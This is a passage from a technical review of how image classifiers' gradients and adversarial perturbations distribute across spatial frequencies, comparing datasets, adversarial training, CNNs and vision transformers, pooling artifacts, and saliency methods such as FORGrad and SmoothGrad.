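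This is also why removing fine detail is a poor defence. The heat map shows errors at nearly all frequencies, so Yin and colleagues expected an attacker who searched only low frequencies to find errors easily.

### How much depends on the dataset?

Maiya and colleagues averaged the DCT of the input gradient over the validation sets of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet (a version of ImageNet reduced to 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images). For standard ResNet-18 models, the gradient was larger at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, and at low and middle frequencies on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They concluded that the frequencies involved in adversarial examples depend on the dataset, and are not inherently high or low.

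They report similar behaviour with other architectures, other image sizes and L2 attacks, so they attribute the pattern to the dataset alone. The image-size control is the most useful of the three, because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than ImageNet ones.

The CIFAR-10 result does not necessarily contradict the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues found. Maiya and colleagues drew their maps with histogram equalisation, which makes a slight slope look as strong as a steep one. Also, one paper measured a finished perturbation, while the other measured the gradient of the largest logit at the attacked image. A CIFAR-10 gradient that rises gently towards high frequencies would fit both results.

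In a second experiment, which used no gradients, Maiya and colleagues trained models on images with frequencies randomly deleted from one band, then tested them on ordinary images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of the block frequencies lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. In the highest quarter, even very high deletion rates had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. This experiment tests which frequencies a model needs in order to learn the labels, not how it responds to an attack, but the datasets differ in the same direction.

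In 2023, Krishnamachari and colleagues used gradient spectra to compare datasets. For standard ResNet-50 models, the spectra peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet, and low frequencies on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Within each dataset, the shape was consistent from image to image.

These curves are sums over rings of frequencies, and they favour high frequencies because those rings contain more waves. The peaks are therefore not equally good evidence. The CIFAR-10 peak is the weakest evidence, because a flat spectrum would also peak near 16 cycles. The curve would show a preference for individual fine waves only if it rose faster than the number of waves per ring.

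The ImageNet peak could even hide a preference for broad waves. Suppose that a wave's power is proportional to

1 / (1 + (r/30)²)

where r is its frequency in cycles per image. The broadest waves have the most power, and a wave at 30 cycles has half as much. The ring sums nevertheless peak at 30 cycles. Ring 30 has about five times the total power of ring 3, although a single wave in ring 3 has about twice the power of a single wave in ring 30.

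The evidence for the SVHN peak is much stronger, because the peak appears despite the effect of summation. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are both 32 by 32 pixels, so each ring contains the same number of waves in both datasets, and that number cannot explain the difference between the two curves.

Heat maps, which have one cell per wave and no rings, show the same pattern. Krishnamachari and colleagues added waves with a norm of 4 to both test sets. The standard CIFAR-10 model made the most errors at medium to high frequencies, and the SVHN model at low to medium ones. Averaged over all the waves, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 31.5% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.4% to 77.4% on SVHN. Most of the waves are fine, so an SVHN model that largely ignores fine detail does well on this average.

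They also trained ResNet-50 models on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy noise, blur, JPEG compression or pixelation. The gradients of these models were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of a model trained on clean pictures. The labels, objects and image size stayed the same, so this is the most direct evidence that a model's frequency sensitivity follows the statistics of its training images.

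Comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are still harder to interpret, because "high" means something different on each. On CIFAR-10, a wave with 16 cycles per image alternates every pixel, which is the finest a horizontal or vertical wave can be. On a 224-pixel ImageNet picture, each of those 16 cycles is 14 pixels long, and the frequency counts as low. Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the range into thirds when they train models to favour certain frequencies, and their low third reaches about 37 cycles on ImageNet. If an ImageNet gradient peaks at 50 cycles, the model is responding to finer parts of the scene than most CIFAR-10 waves can show, even though the paper calls the ImageNet peak "middle" and the CIFAR-10 peak "high".

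Relative to each dataset's frequency range, the CIFAR-10 model relies more on fine detail than the ImageNet model does. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all frequencies above 7 cycles from CIFAR-10 test pictures, keeping the lowest 44% of a range that extends to 16 cycles. The standard model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 24.9%. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, they removed all frequencies above 37 cycles, keeping the lowest 33% of a range that extends to 112, and accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 77.2%.

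### What adversarial training changes

In nearly all the measurements, adversarial training gives low frequencies a larger share of the gradient or perturbation. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a spectrum like that of natural images. Krishnamachari and colleagues' curves for adversarially trained models peaked at low frequencies on CIFAR-10, SVHN and, for several architectures, ImageNet. As with SVHN, ring summation cannot have produced these peaks.

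On CIFAR-10, adversarial training shifted models' sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, standard models were already more sensitive to lower frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated the gradient further. Maiya and colleagues therefore object to the usual description of adversarial training as causing a shift from high to low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues suggest that this might explain why adversarially trained models have readable gradients. Methods that generate pictures of what a network responds to often favour low frequencies to make the results look more like objects. This can only be part of the explanation, because blurring a map of pure noise also makes it low-frequency but does not make it mark a dog's outline.

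A frequency band can make up a larger share of a model's gradient even when the model is less sensitive in that band. Suppose a standard model's gradient has a power of 10 at low frequencies and 90 at high ones, and an adversarially trained model's has 6 and 4. The low-frequency share rises from 10% to 60%, yet the second model is less sensitive in both bands. The spectra of Krishnamachari and colleagues are shares, so they cannot show whether adversarial training made a model more or less sensitive to low frequencies.

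For large waves, Yin's heat maps show that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was far more robust than the standard one at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest. Yin and colleagues confirmed the low-frequency result by restricting random noise of length 8 to the central 3 by 3 cells of the spectrum, which hold the lowest frequencies. The standard model then had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. Ordinary image corruptions showed the same pattern. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 70% to 82% on images with speckle noise, but lowered it from 90% to 73% on images with fog, which changes mostly low frequencies.

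The difference between shares and amounts may also explain why two papers seem to disagree about training with Gaussian noise. In Yin's heat maps, this training greatly improved robustness at high frequencies, but in the gradient spectra of Krishnamachari and colleagues, it moved the curve only slightly towards low frequencies. These results could both hold if noise training shrinks the gradient by similar factors at all frequencies, because waves would then do much less damage while the shares hardly changed. The two papers used different networks and drew the noise differently, and nobody has checked this explanation by making both measurements on the same model.

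Two papers from 2026 extend the comparison to newer models. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) computed the spectra of L-infinity PGD perturbations with 20 steps and the usual budgets. They averaged the DFT magnitudes over images and colour channels and rescaled each map to between 0 and 1. They tested a standard model, an adversarially trained model, and a linear classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model, which had been trained to remove noise from images but not on adversarial examples.

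On CIFAR-10, the perturbations against the diffusion-based classifier had little high-frequency content and resembled those against the adversarially trained model. The diffusion-based classifier resisted small perturbations better than the standard model, but Huang and colleagues found that it still needed robust training to be competitive at the usual perturbation budgets. Perturbations against a model can therefore be mostly low-frequency even without adversarial training, but the model then has only part of the robustness that such training provides.

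On ImageNet, the standard model was a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them together. Its perturbations had less high-frequency content than those of the standard CIFAR-10 model, but they had the strongest middle frequencies of the three ImageNet systems. The diffusion-based result is harder to interpret on ImageNet because the diffusion model used there works on a compressed code of the image, and the encoder that produces the code also shapes the gradient.

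### A high-frequency share on a logarithmic scale

The other 2026 paper, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, gives one number for each of twelve ImageNet models. They averaged the gradient over a batch of images, took its DFT, and converted the magnitudes to a logarithmic scale. They then averaged these values within rings and computed the share above half of the maximum frequency:

| Model | Training | High-frequency share |
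|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Standard | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.55 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | Standard | 0.55 |
| VGG-16 | Standard | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.48 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 0.47 |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 0.42 |
| Inception-v3 | Standard | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Standard | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | Adversarial | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | Adversarial | 0.31 |
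| ViT-B (Mo) (transformer) | Adversarial | 0.17 |

The mean is 0.48 for the eight standard models and 0.28 for the three adversarially trained ones. The gap is similar within each architecture, at 0.20 to 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for ViT-B. However, the standard ViT-B/16 scores only slightly above an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Jiang and Chen point out that this is a ratio of log-magnitudes, not of energies. The logarithm has a further consequence, which is that the share can depend on the gradient's size as well as its pattern. Suppose that the measure uses log(1 + m), a common choice for a magnitude m, and that a spectrum has one low ring with magnitude 10 and one high ring with magnitude 1. The high ring's share is

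log 2 / (log 11 + log 2) = 0.22

The share rises to 0.40 if every derivative becomes 100 times larger and falls to 0.09 if every derivative becomes 100 times smaller. A share of power would stay at about 0.01 in both cases, because the pattern is the same. A plain logarithm, without the added 1, also makes the share depend on the size of the derivatives. Scaling all gradients to the same length before taking logarithms would prevent this.

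Adversarially trained models tend to have smaller loss gradients than standard ones. Unless Jiang and Chen first scaled the gradients to a common size, part of the gap between 0.48 and 0.28 could reflect smaller gradients instead of lower frequencies. Averaging the gradient over images before the transform may add to the problem, because unrelated waves cancel and the magnitudes that enter the logarithm shrink. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, which is credible because the power spectra of Krishnamachari and colleagues show it too and do not depend on gradient size.

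### Do vision transformers respond to lower frequencies?

Krishnamachari and colleagues found clear differences between standard models trained on ImageNet, although Maiya and colleagues attributed the frequency pattern to the dataset alone. Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies. ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks were sensitive across the spectrum, but less so at the high end. A vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, which conflicts with most later work.

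*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* measured accuracy on clean and attacked images after a low-pass filter, which removes everything above a chosen frequency. It raised the cutoff step by step, starting with only the lowest frequencies. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two accuracies were nearly identical at first. Accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the fine detail returned. For the transformers ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, the two accuracies already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low and middle frequencies. The paper found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with four attacks. It concludes that attacks work through middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies on transformers.

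The test has a weakness, because the filter removes image content along with the perturbation, and an attack can only lower accuracy that the model still has. After everything above 5 cycles was removed, the standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 of Krishnamachari and colleagues scored only 18.6% on clean pictures, when guessing would give 10%. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy therefore had to be small there, however harmful the low-frequency part of the perturbation was. If transformers recognise blurred pictures better, they have more accuracy to lose at low frequencies. The results for adversarially trained convolutional networks in the same paper are consistent with this explanation. Such networks cope well with blur, and their gap also appeared at low and middle frequencies.

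The paper also tested a swap that avoids this weakness by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, so no content is missing. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell gradually as more of the frequencies came from the attacked image. The same swap on a transformer would be a fairer comparison than the filter.

Image size could matter as well. A ViT-B/16 would split a 32-by-32 picture into only four patches, so people usually enlarge CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 pixels for it. All the original detail then lies below about 16 cycles per image, out of a possible 112. If the filter came after such an enlargement, the transformer's "low frequency" range would include nearly everything in the original picture.

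Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2024), compared attacks that change an image's pixel values with attacks that change the waves that make up the image. Their magnitude attack changes the strength of each wave, and their phase attack shifts the position of its crests. Each attack searches for a change with a small L2 norm that raises the loss. They ran the attacks at a wide range of strengths on ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition.

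The pixel attack worked best against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack worked best against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. At strengths where most attacks succeeded, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to magnitude and phase changes. Kim and colleagues report that the damaging phase changes were mostly at low frequencies, and conclude that transformers rely more on phase and on low-frequency information.

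Some of that low-frequency concentration comes from the attack itself. Shifting a wave of amplitude A by a small angle θ changes its coefficient by about Aθ. In a photograph where amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, shifting a 1-cycle wave and a 10-cycle wave by the same angle changes the 1-cycle wave's coefficient ten times as much. The phase attack is therefore biased toward low frequencies, whatever the model. That bias does not explain why the attack did better against transformers than against ResNets, so the results are still useful for comparing architectures, even if the absolute frequencies are unreliable.

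Set side by side, the findings for standard models are:

| Source | What it measured | Images | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Gradient power, summed in rings | ImageNet | Middle and high | Mostly broad, declining at the high end |
| Kim and colleagues | Success of pixel, magnitude and phase attacks | ImageNet-style photographs | Most vulnerable to phase changes, mainly at low frequencies | Most vulnerable to pixel changes |
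| *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* | Accuracy on filtered attacked images | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Low and middle | Middle and high |
| Jiang and Chen | High-frequency share of log-magnitudes | ImageNet | ViT-B/16 0.37, Swin-B 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.57 |
| Huang and colleagues | PGD perturbation magnitude | ImageNet | Strong middle frequencies | – |

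The sharpest conflict is between Krishnamachari and colleagues and Jiang and Chen, who both took gradients of a ViT on ImageNet. Some of it arises because the first paper summed over each ring and the second averaged. But summing affects all architectures alike, so it doesn't explain why the ViT ranks above most convolutional networks in one paper and below all of them in the other.

The logarithm could reverse the order. Suppose a ring contains 100 waves, and one of them has 1,000 times the power of each of the others. That wave makes the ring's total power 11 times as large as it would otherwise be, but barely changes the ring's average log-magnitude. If a ViT's gradient has a few isolated peaks at high frequencies, perhaps from the grid of patches, they would greatly increase a power sum but barely change Jiang and Chen's share. Small gradients alone could also give a ViT a low share.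 Colour is another difference to check, since Krishnamachari and colleagues average the three channels before the transform and so measure sensitivity only to grey waves.

The conflict with Kim and colleagues' result is milder, because a gradient describes the effect of the smallest changes and their result appeared only for larger ones. When the attacked image typically differed from the original by less than about one brightness level (a similarity above 45 to 50 decibels), ViT-B and ViT-L were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase attacks. A ViT's gradient at the original image could therefore be weighted towards high frequencies even if larger low-frequency changes do unusual damage.

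The models also differed in training data and methods. Most of Kim's transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the standard ImageNet, and the ResNets were not. Kim and colleagues found that this pretraining made a ViT-B more robust to large changes, especially in magnitude and phase. They also report similar trends when all the models were trained only on the standard ImageNet, so the extra data cannot explain the whole difference between architectures. DeiT-S, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like the ResNets, but a version trained without that teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

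The division into transformers and convolutional networks may be too coarse. In Jiang and Chen's figures, Swin-B has the same share as ResNet-50, while the convolutional Inception-v3 is close to ViT-B/16. Krishnamachari and colleagues had also found Inception-v3 unusually sensitive to low frequencies, so two quite different measures agree on that network, though they disagree on ViT-B/16. Computing power sums, power averages and log-magnitudes from the same gradients of the same weights would show how much of that disagreement comes from the model.

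## How much of the pattern comes from the network's design and from differentiation itself?

Two networks can have different gradient spectra because they learned different things from their training images, or because their layers pass derivatives back in different ways. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps separate these causes, since an untrained network has a design but has learned nothing. Muzellec and colleagues did this in 2024 and traced much of the high-frequency noise in convolutional networks' gradients to the layers that shrink the image.

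### One pixel per window

Most convolutional networks shrink their internal grids several times before producing the logits. During backpropagation through a max-pooling layer with 2-by-2 windows, only the largest of the four values in each window receives a derivative. The other three get zero because a tiny change to any of them would leave the layer's output unchanged.

Take the row 5, 3, 7, 2 and pool it in pairs. Max-pooling outputs 5 and 7. If the loss has a derivative of 1 with respect to each output, the two kinds of pooling return these gradients:

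| Layer | Gradient at the four inputs | Power in the unitary DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Average-pooling | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Although the incoming derivatives were uniform, max-pooling produced a pattern with as much power at the finest frequency as in the constant level, while average-pooling added no variation.

In a real picture the largest value sits in different corners of different windows, so the grid is irregular. Suppose that the incoming gradient is even and each winner's position is random. Three quarters of the returned power is then new, and for a wave with u and v cycles across N pixels it is proportional to

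1 − cos²(πu/N) cos²(πv/N)

On a 224-pixel grid, a horizontal wave with 14 cycles gets 4% as much of this new power as the finest wave, and one with 56 cycles gets 50%.

A strided convolution also shrinks the grid, by moving its filter more than one pixel at a time. A three-pixel filter that moves in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are in two windows, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 are in only one. If all the weights and incoming derivatives are 1, the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so each 2-by-2 block holds the values 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the map shows a checkerboard. A four-pixel filter would cover every pixel twice, but unequal weights could still leave a pattern, because half the pixels would receive the first and third weights and the other half the second and fourth.

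### The jumps at pooling layers

To measure fine detail, Muzellec and colleagues took the DFT of the gradient, averaged its amplitude over all directions at each frequency, and fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. A steeply negative slope means little fine detail, while a slope near zero means a lot. Averaging avoids the bias of ring sums, so a flat spectrum gives a slope of zero.

In a trained ResNet-50, the slope jumped towards zero at each max-pooling layer between blocks and stayed roughly stable within each block. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients had much less high-frequency power throughout the network. VGG-16 gave the same result, except that its trained convolutions smoothed the gradient again after each jump.

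The ResNet swap cannot show how much of the effect comes from taking a maximum, because it also replaced the strided convolutions. In a test on VGG-16, moving the pooling windows one pixel at a time instead of two reduced the added high-frequency power, although the layer still took a maximum. Moving them four pixels at a time made little further difference. Skipping positions therefore matters as well as taking the maximum. The slopes can be compared only within a block, because the grid changes size between blocks.

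The untrained network shows that design alone can make a gradient look like static, so this appearance is weak evidence that a network has learned to use fine detail. Training may still matter, since pooling layers cannot explain why the same ResNet-50 design has different gradient spectra on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Max-pooling cannot be the general cause either. Muzellec and colleagues report consistent results for ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network, and for a ViT, neither of which uses max-pooling. ConvNeXt shrinks its grid with strided convolutions, which can produce similar patterns. The researchers suggest that a different mechanism may be at work in the ViT, since transformers have no pooling or striding.

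Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) point out in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that the first layer of a vision transformer (ViT) applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution with a stride of one patch. With 16-pixel patches, every pixel belongs to exactly one window, so the layer covers the image evenly. If all the patches received the same derivatives, the gradient would repeat every 16 pixels, and in a 224-pixel image all its power would lie at multiples of 14 cycles per image. Real patches receive different derivatives, so these frequencies could make up only part of the gradient's spectrum.

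### Filtering the gradient

If the fine detail comes from the shrinking layers, removing it might improve an attribution map. Muzellec and colleagues' method, FORGrad, takes the DFT of the gradient, deletes everything above a cutoff frequency and transforms back. For each network and attribution method, they chose the cutoff that maximised the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then tested it on other images. In one example, the best cutoff kept fewer than 1% of the waves.

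The combined scores before and after filtering were:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

The gains were largest on ResNet-50, as expected if the pooling account is right, but the method made Integrated Gradients worse on ConvNeXt.

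Nearly all of the improvement was in the insertion score. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise as the blank image, filtering raised the saliency map's insertion score on ResNet-50 from 0.27 to 0.37. Its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09.

The deletion test favours scattered maps whatever they mark, which puts smoothed maps at a disadvantage. Muzellec and colleagues showed this in a control experiment by scoring maps with a single randomly placed blob, then scattering each blob's pixels over the picture. Scattering improved the deletion score from 0.205 to 0.138, close to the 0.127 of a real saliency map. The filtered maps kept almost the same score despite this disadvantage, which suggests that they ranked regions somewhat better.

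### Is the removed part noise?

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise. Their main evidence is a test of the first-order approximation, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g · ε. They perturbed images by steps ε of various sizes and compared the model's output with the approximation computed from gradients filtered at different cutoffs. The filtered gradients gave errors close to those of the full gradient. Replacing the gradients with zeros, shuffled values or random noise gave clearly larger errors.

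The result depends on the direction of the step, which they do not state. The gradient is the sum of a part below the cutoff, g_low, and a part above it, g_high. Dropping g_high changes the approximation by g_high · ε, where ε is the step. This change is zero for a smooth step, however large g_high is, and usually small for a random one. But an attacker can move along g_high, which makes the change as large as possible for a step of that length.

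Suppose 30% of the gradient's power lies above the cutoff. An L2 attack that uses only the removed part still gets √0.3, or 55%, of the full attack's first-order gain, although the gain computed from the filtered gradient is zero. On an ImageNet picture, a random step of the same length would typically change the removed part's first-order term by 388 times less than this attack does. The filtered gradient can therefore be accurate for ordinary changes and still miss a direction that an attacker could use. Muzellec and colleagues ran no attacks, so their test doesn't show how much damage an attack using the removed part can do over a step of realistic size.

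Part of the pooling pattern may be less useful to an attacker than its derivatives suggest. Suppose a window's two largest values are 0.500 and 0.498. Raising the larger one by any amount raises the output by the same amount. Lowering it by 0.004 lowers the output by only 0.002, because the other value then becomes the maximum. The derivative is exact for a tiny step in either direction but overstates the effect of a longer downward step, although PGD can adjust at its next step.

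Muzellec and colleagues also suggest that filtering gradients during training might make networks more robust, but they did not test this. Filtering the gradient of a finished network cannot make it more robust, because that changes the gradient map but not the classifier. An attacker who used the filtered gradient would miss some directions, much as happens with gradient masking.

### Differentiation amplifies fast changes

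Even without pooling or stride, taking a derivative favours some features of a function over others. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this using a different kind of frequency. If one pixel changes gradually from black (0) to white (1) while the others stay fixed, the model's output traces a curve that can be written as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency ω repeats ω times over that range.

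Differentiating a wave of height a gives

d/dt [a sin(2πωt)] = 2πωa cos(2πωt)

so the derivative multiplies each wave's height by 2πω. Suppose that the output contains a slow wave with ω = 1 and height 1, and a fast ripple with ω = 40 and height 0.05. The ripple is a twentieth as high as the slow wave, but its derivative is twice as large. It also repeats every 6.4 brightness levels, so an attacker who moves the pixel further than half that distance starts to lose the gain.

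Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, as SmoothGrad does, multiplies the height of each wave by exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which damps fast waves most. Combined with the derivative, this gives each wave a factor of

2πω exp(−2π²σ²ω²)

The factor is zero at ω = 0, peaks at ω = 1/(2πσ) and then falls towards zero. SmoothGrad is therefore a band-pass filter, and the person making the map chooses the band by choosing σ. Doubling σ halves both the band's central frequency and its width. In the example above, noise with σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, reduces the ripple's derivative from twice that of the slow wave to less than a tenth.

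The choice of noise level σ can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose the output follows a wave of height 1 for both pixels, with frequency ω = 1 for pixel A and ω = 10 for pixel B. At σ = 0.01, B's factor is about eight times A's. At σ = 0.1, B's factor is nearly zero and A ranks far higher. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that such reversals explain why SquareGrad maps of the same image can contradict each other at different noise levels.

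Their formula for SquareGrad is doubtful. It weights the power at each frequency by

ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²)

which falls to zero as the noise grows. For a single wave sin(2πωt), however, the average squared derivative settles at 2π²ω² under heavy noise. The formula would fit a method that averages the gradients before squaring them, but SquareGrad squares first. Its maps may still change with σ, since more noise brings in gradients from further away, but the band-pass description fits only plain SmoothGrad.

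Mehrpanah and colleagues also assume that the network responds linearly to the distribution of noisy inputs. They call this a strong assumption and defend it only for inputs close to the image.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

Spatial frequency describes how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel across one image. The frequency in the SmoothGrad formula describes how the output varies as a pixel's value changes. Either can be high while the other is low, as two functions of a row of four pixels show:

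| Function | Gradient across the row | Output as a pixel changes | Effect of a spatial low-pass filter | Effect of SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | A straight line | Removes the gradient | None |
| sin(80π × mean of the four pixels) | The same at every pixel | A fast wave | None | Removes nearly all of the gradient |

FORGrad and SmoothGrad both make maps look smoother, but they remove different things. Mehrpanah and colleagues make this distinction, and add that in their experiments the output was more likely to change quickly for features with high spatial frequency.

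Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for this link in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that sharp transitions in a trained network's output also produce fine detail in its gradient if neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. This cannot hold for every function, since the first function in the table has no sharp transitions. Their proof relies on an approximation near a single transition and on a theory of very wide networks.

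They tested the link by making the transitions gentler. They trained plain convolutional networks with a smooth substitute for the ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus approaches a ReLU as β grows. It might smooth the gradient across the image through its effect on the backward pass. At inputs of +1 and −1, softplus with β = 0.9 passes back 71% and 29% of the incoming gradient, where a ReLU passes back all and none of it, so the gradients at neighbouring positions with inputs on either side of zero differ less.

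The measure was "expected frequency", the power-weighted average spatial frequency of the gradient. Over ten training runs per setting, it rose on average with β on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two image sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the paper's scale, the gradient of one Imagenette network scored 0.390 with ReLUs and 0.202 with β = 0.9. SmoothGrad reduced the ReLU network's score only to 0.286. The activation function therefore also affects the spatial spectrum, a factor Muzellec's account does not include.

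Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues use the same measure to judge faithfulness. If SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, they count the difference, 0.104, as a gap between the explanation and the model. This is a weak test, because two different maps can have the same average frequency. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007 on the same network, although it measures something different from the plain gradient.

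The smooth network's plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, but it faithfully describes a different classifier. A smoother gradient is also not necessarily smaller. The researchers replaced the gradient values with ranks before computing the spectrum, so their measure does not show how much a small attack could raise the loss.

### Why convolutional networks respond to waves

A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so it can change a wave's strength and position but not its frequency. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) turns a constant row into zeros and multiplies the finest alternating wave by 4. Two such layers multiply that wave by 16. The blur filter (1, 2, 1)/4 leaves a constant row unchanged and erases the finest wave.

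Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) extend this to many layers and channels in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. They prove that in a stack of linear convolutions with a stride of 1, the input change that moves the output most can be a single Fourier wave. This wave can have a low frequency, as the blur filter shows.

With a larger stride, the most effective change can combine several waves, because waves that match at the sampled positions are indistinguishable. For example, across 224 pixels with a stride of 2, a wave of 10 cycles can match one of 102 cycles at every sampled position. The backward pass can turn a broad pattern into both waves, which is the checkerboard effect described in terms of frequency.

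The proofs assume that the image wraps around at its edges, and they leave out ReLUs and max-pooling. They also deal with how much a layer's output changes, and a change in that output may not change the predicted label. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore tested real networks by adding one fixed wave to every image and counting how many predictions changed.

The most effective wave changed between 51% and 82% of predictions on CIFAR-10 across four convolutional networks, with no pixel changing by more than 10 brightness levels. Random noise within the same limit changed 5% to 8%. Setting a single pixel to its maximum changed almost none, although such a change can have a similar L2 length. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, was less sensitive to waves on most datasets. This suggests that the sensitivity comes from convolution and not simply from the images.

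On ImageNet, the four convolutional networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to the highest. The same wave changed 35% to 50% of predictions in all four networks, with the perturbation limited to 10 levels. On the smaller datasets, FGSM perturbations had most of their power at the frequencies to which each network was sensitive, so the gradient and the wave test gave consistent results.

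### Do short filters favour high frequencies?

Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that short filters push networks towards high frequencies. They rely on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a filter that covers few pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. A three-pixel filter cannot respond only to one broad wave, as a filter the width of the image can.

Shrinking a filter can spread its power across more frequencies and still lower the high-frequency share. For example, a full-width filter that alternates between 1 and −1 has all its power at the highest frequency, and cutting it down to one pixel spreads that power evenly across all frequencies. The argument therefore works only if the wide filter would mostly learn low frequencies, which is plausible for photographs but depends on the data as well as the design.

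The experiments are more convincing. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the spectra of attacks on them. Attacks on networks with short filters had more high-frequency content than attacks on networks with full-width filters, and more depth strengthened the effect. The effect was much weaker when the short filters differed from place to place across the image. The full effect therefore requires short filters that the network reuses across the image.

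In another test they hid a signal for each class in a ring of low, middle or high frequencies, in both the training and the test images. A network that could learn the signal would score far above the roughly 40% that such simple networks usually reach. Accuracy for three-layer linear networks was:

| Network | Low ring | Middle ring | High ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short filters, shared across the image | 100% | 94% | 98% |
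| Short filters, different at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Full-width filters | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |

The hidden signal was a thousand times weaker in the high-frequency ring than in the low-frequency one, so results can't be compared across columns. Within the high-frequency column, only the ordinary convolutional design learned the signal well.

The link between learned weights and attacks is weaker. In a linear network, a simple L2 step between two classes would have the same spectrum as the weights, but in the linear networks tested, the rank correlation between the spectra of weights and perturbations was only 0.24 to 0.35. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that a successful attack needs only some of the sensitive directions. Their main attack, L-infinity PGD, may also have lowered the correlation, because it takes the sign of the gradient,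 which by itself changes the spectrum. On MNIST, where fine detail carries little information about the digit, the network designs showed no difference.

Perturbations against vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had more low-frequency power than those against a ResNet-18 whose training was stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. Smaller patches shifted the spectrum toward higher frequencies, as shorter filters do. Giving each patch position its own weights in the first layer, which removes the convolution there, shifted it back toward lower frequencies.

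These design changes affected whether the perturbations were mostly coarse or mostly fine, but L-infinity PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7% of test images for every network. Because the success rates were all so close to 100%, the experiment cannot rank the designs by robustness. Ranking them would require weaker attacks or smaller perturbation budgets.

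## Do the maps predict which attacks succeed?

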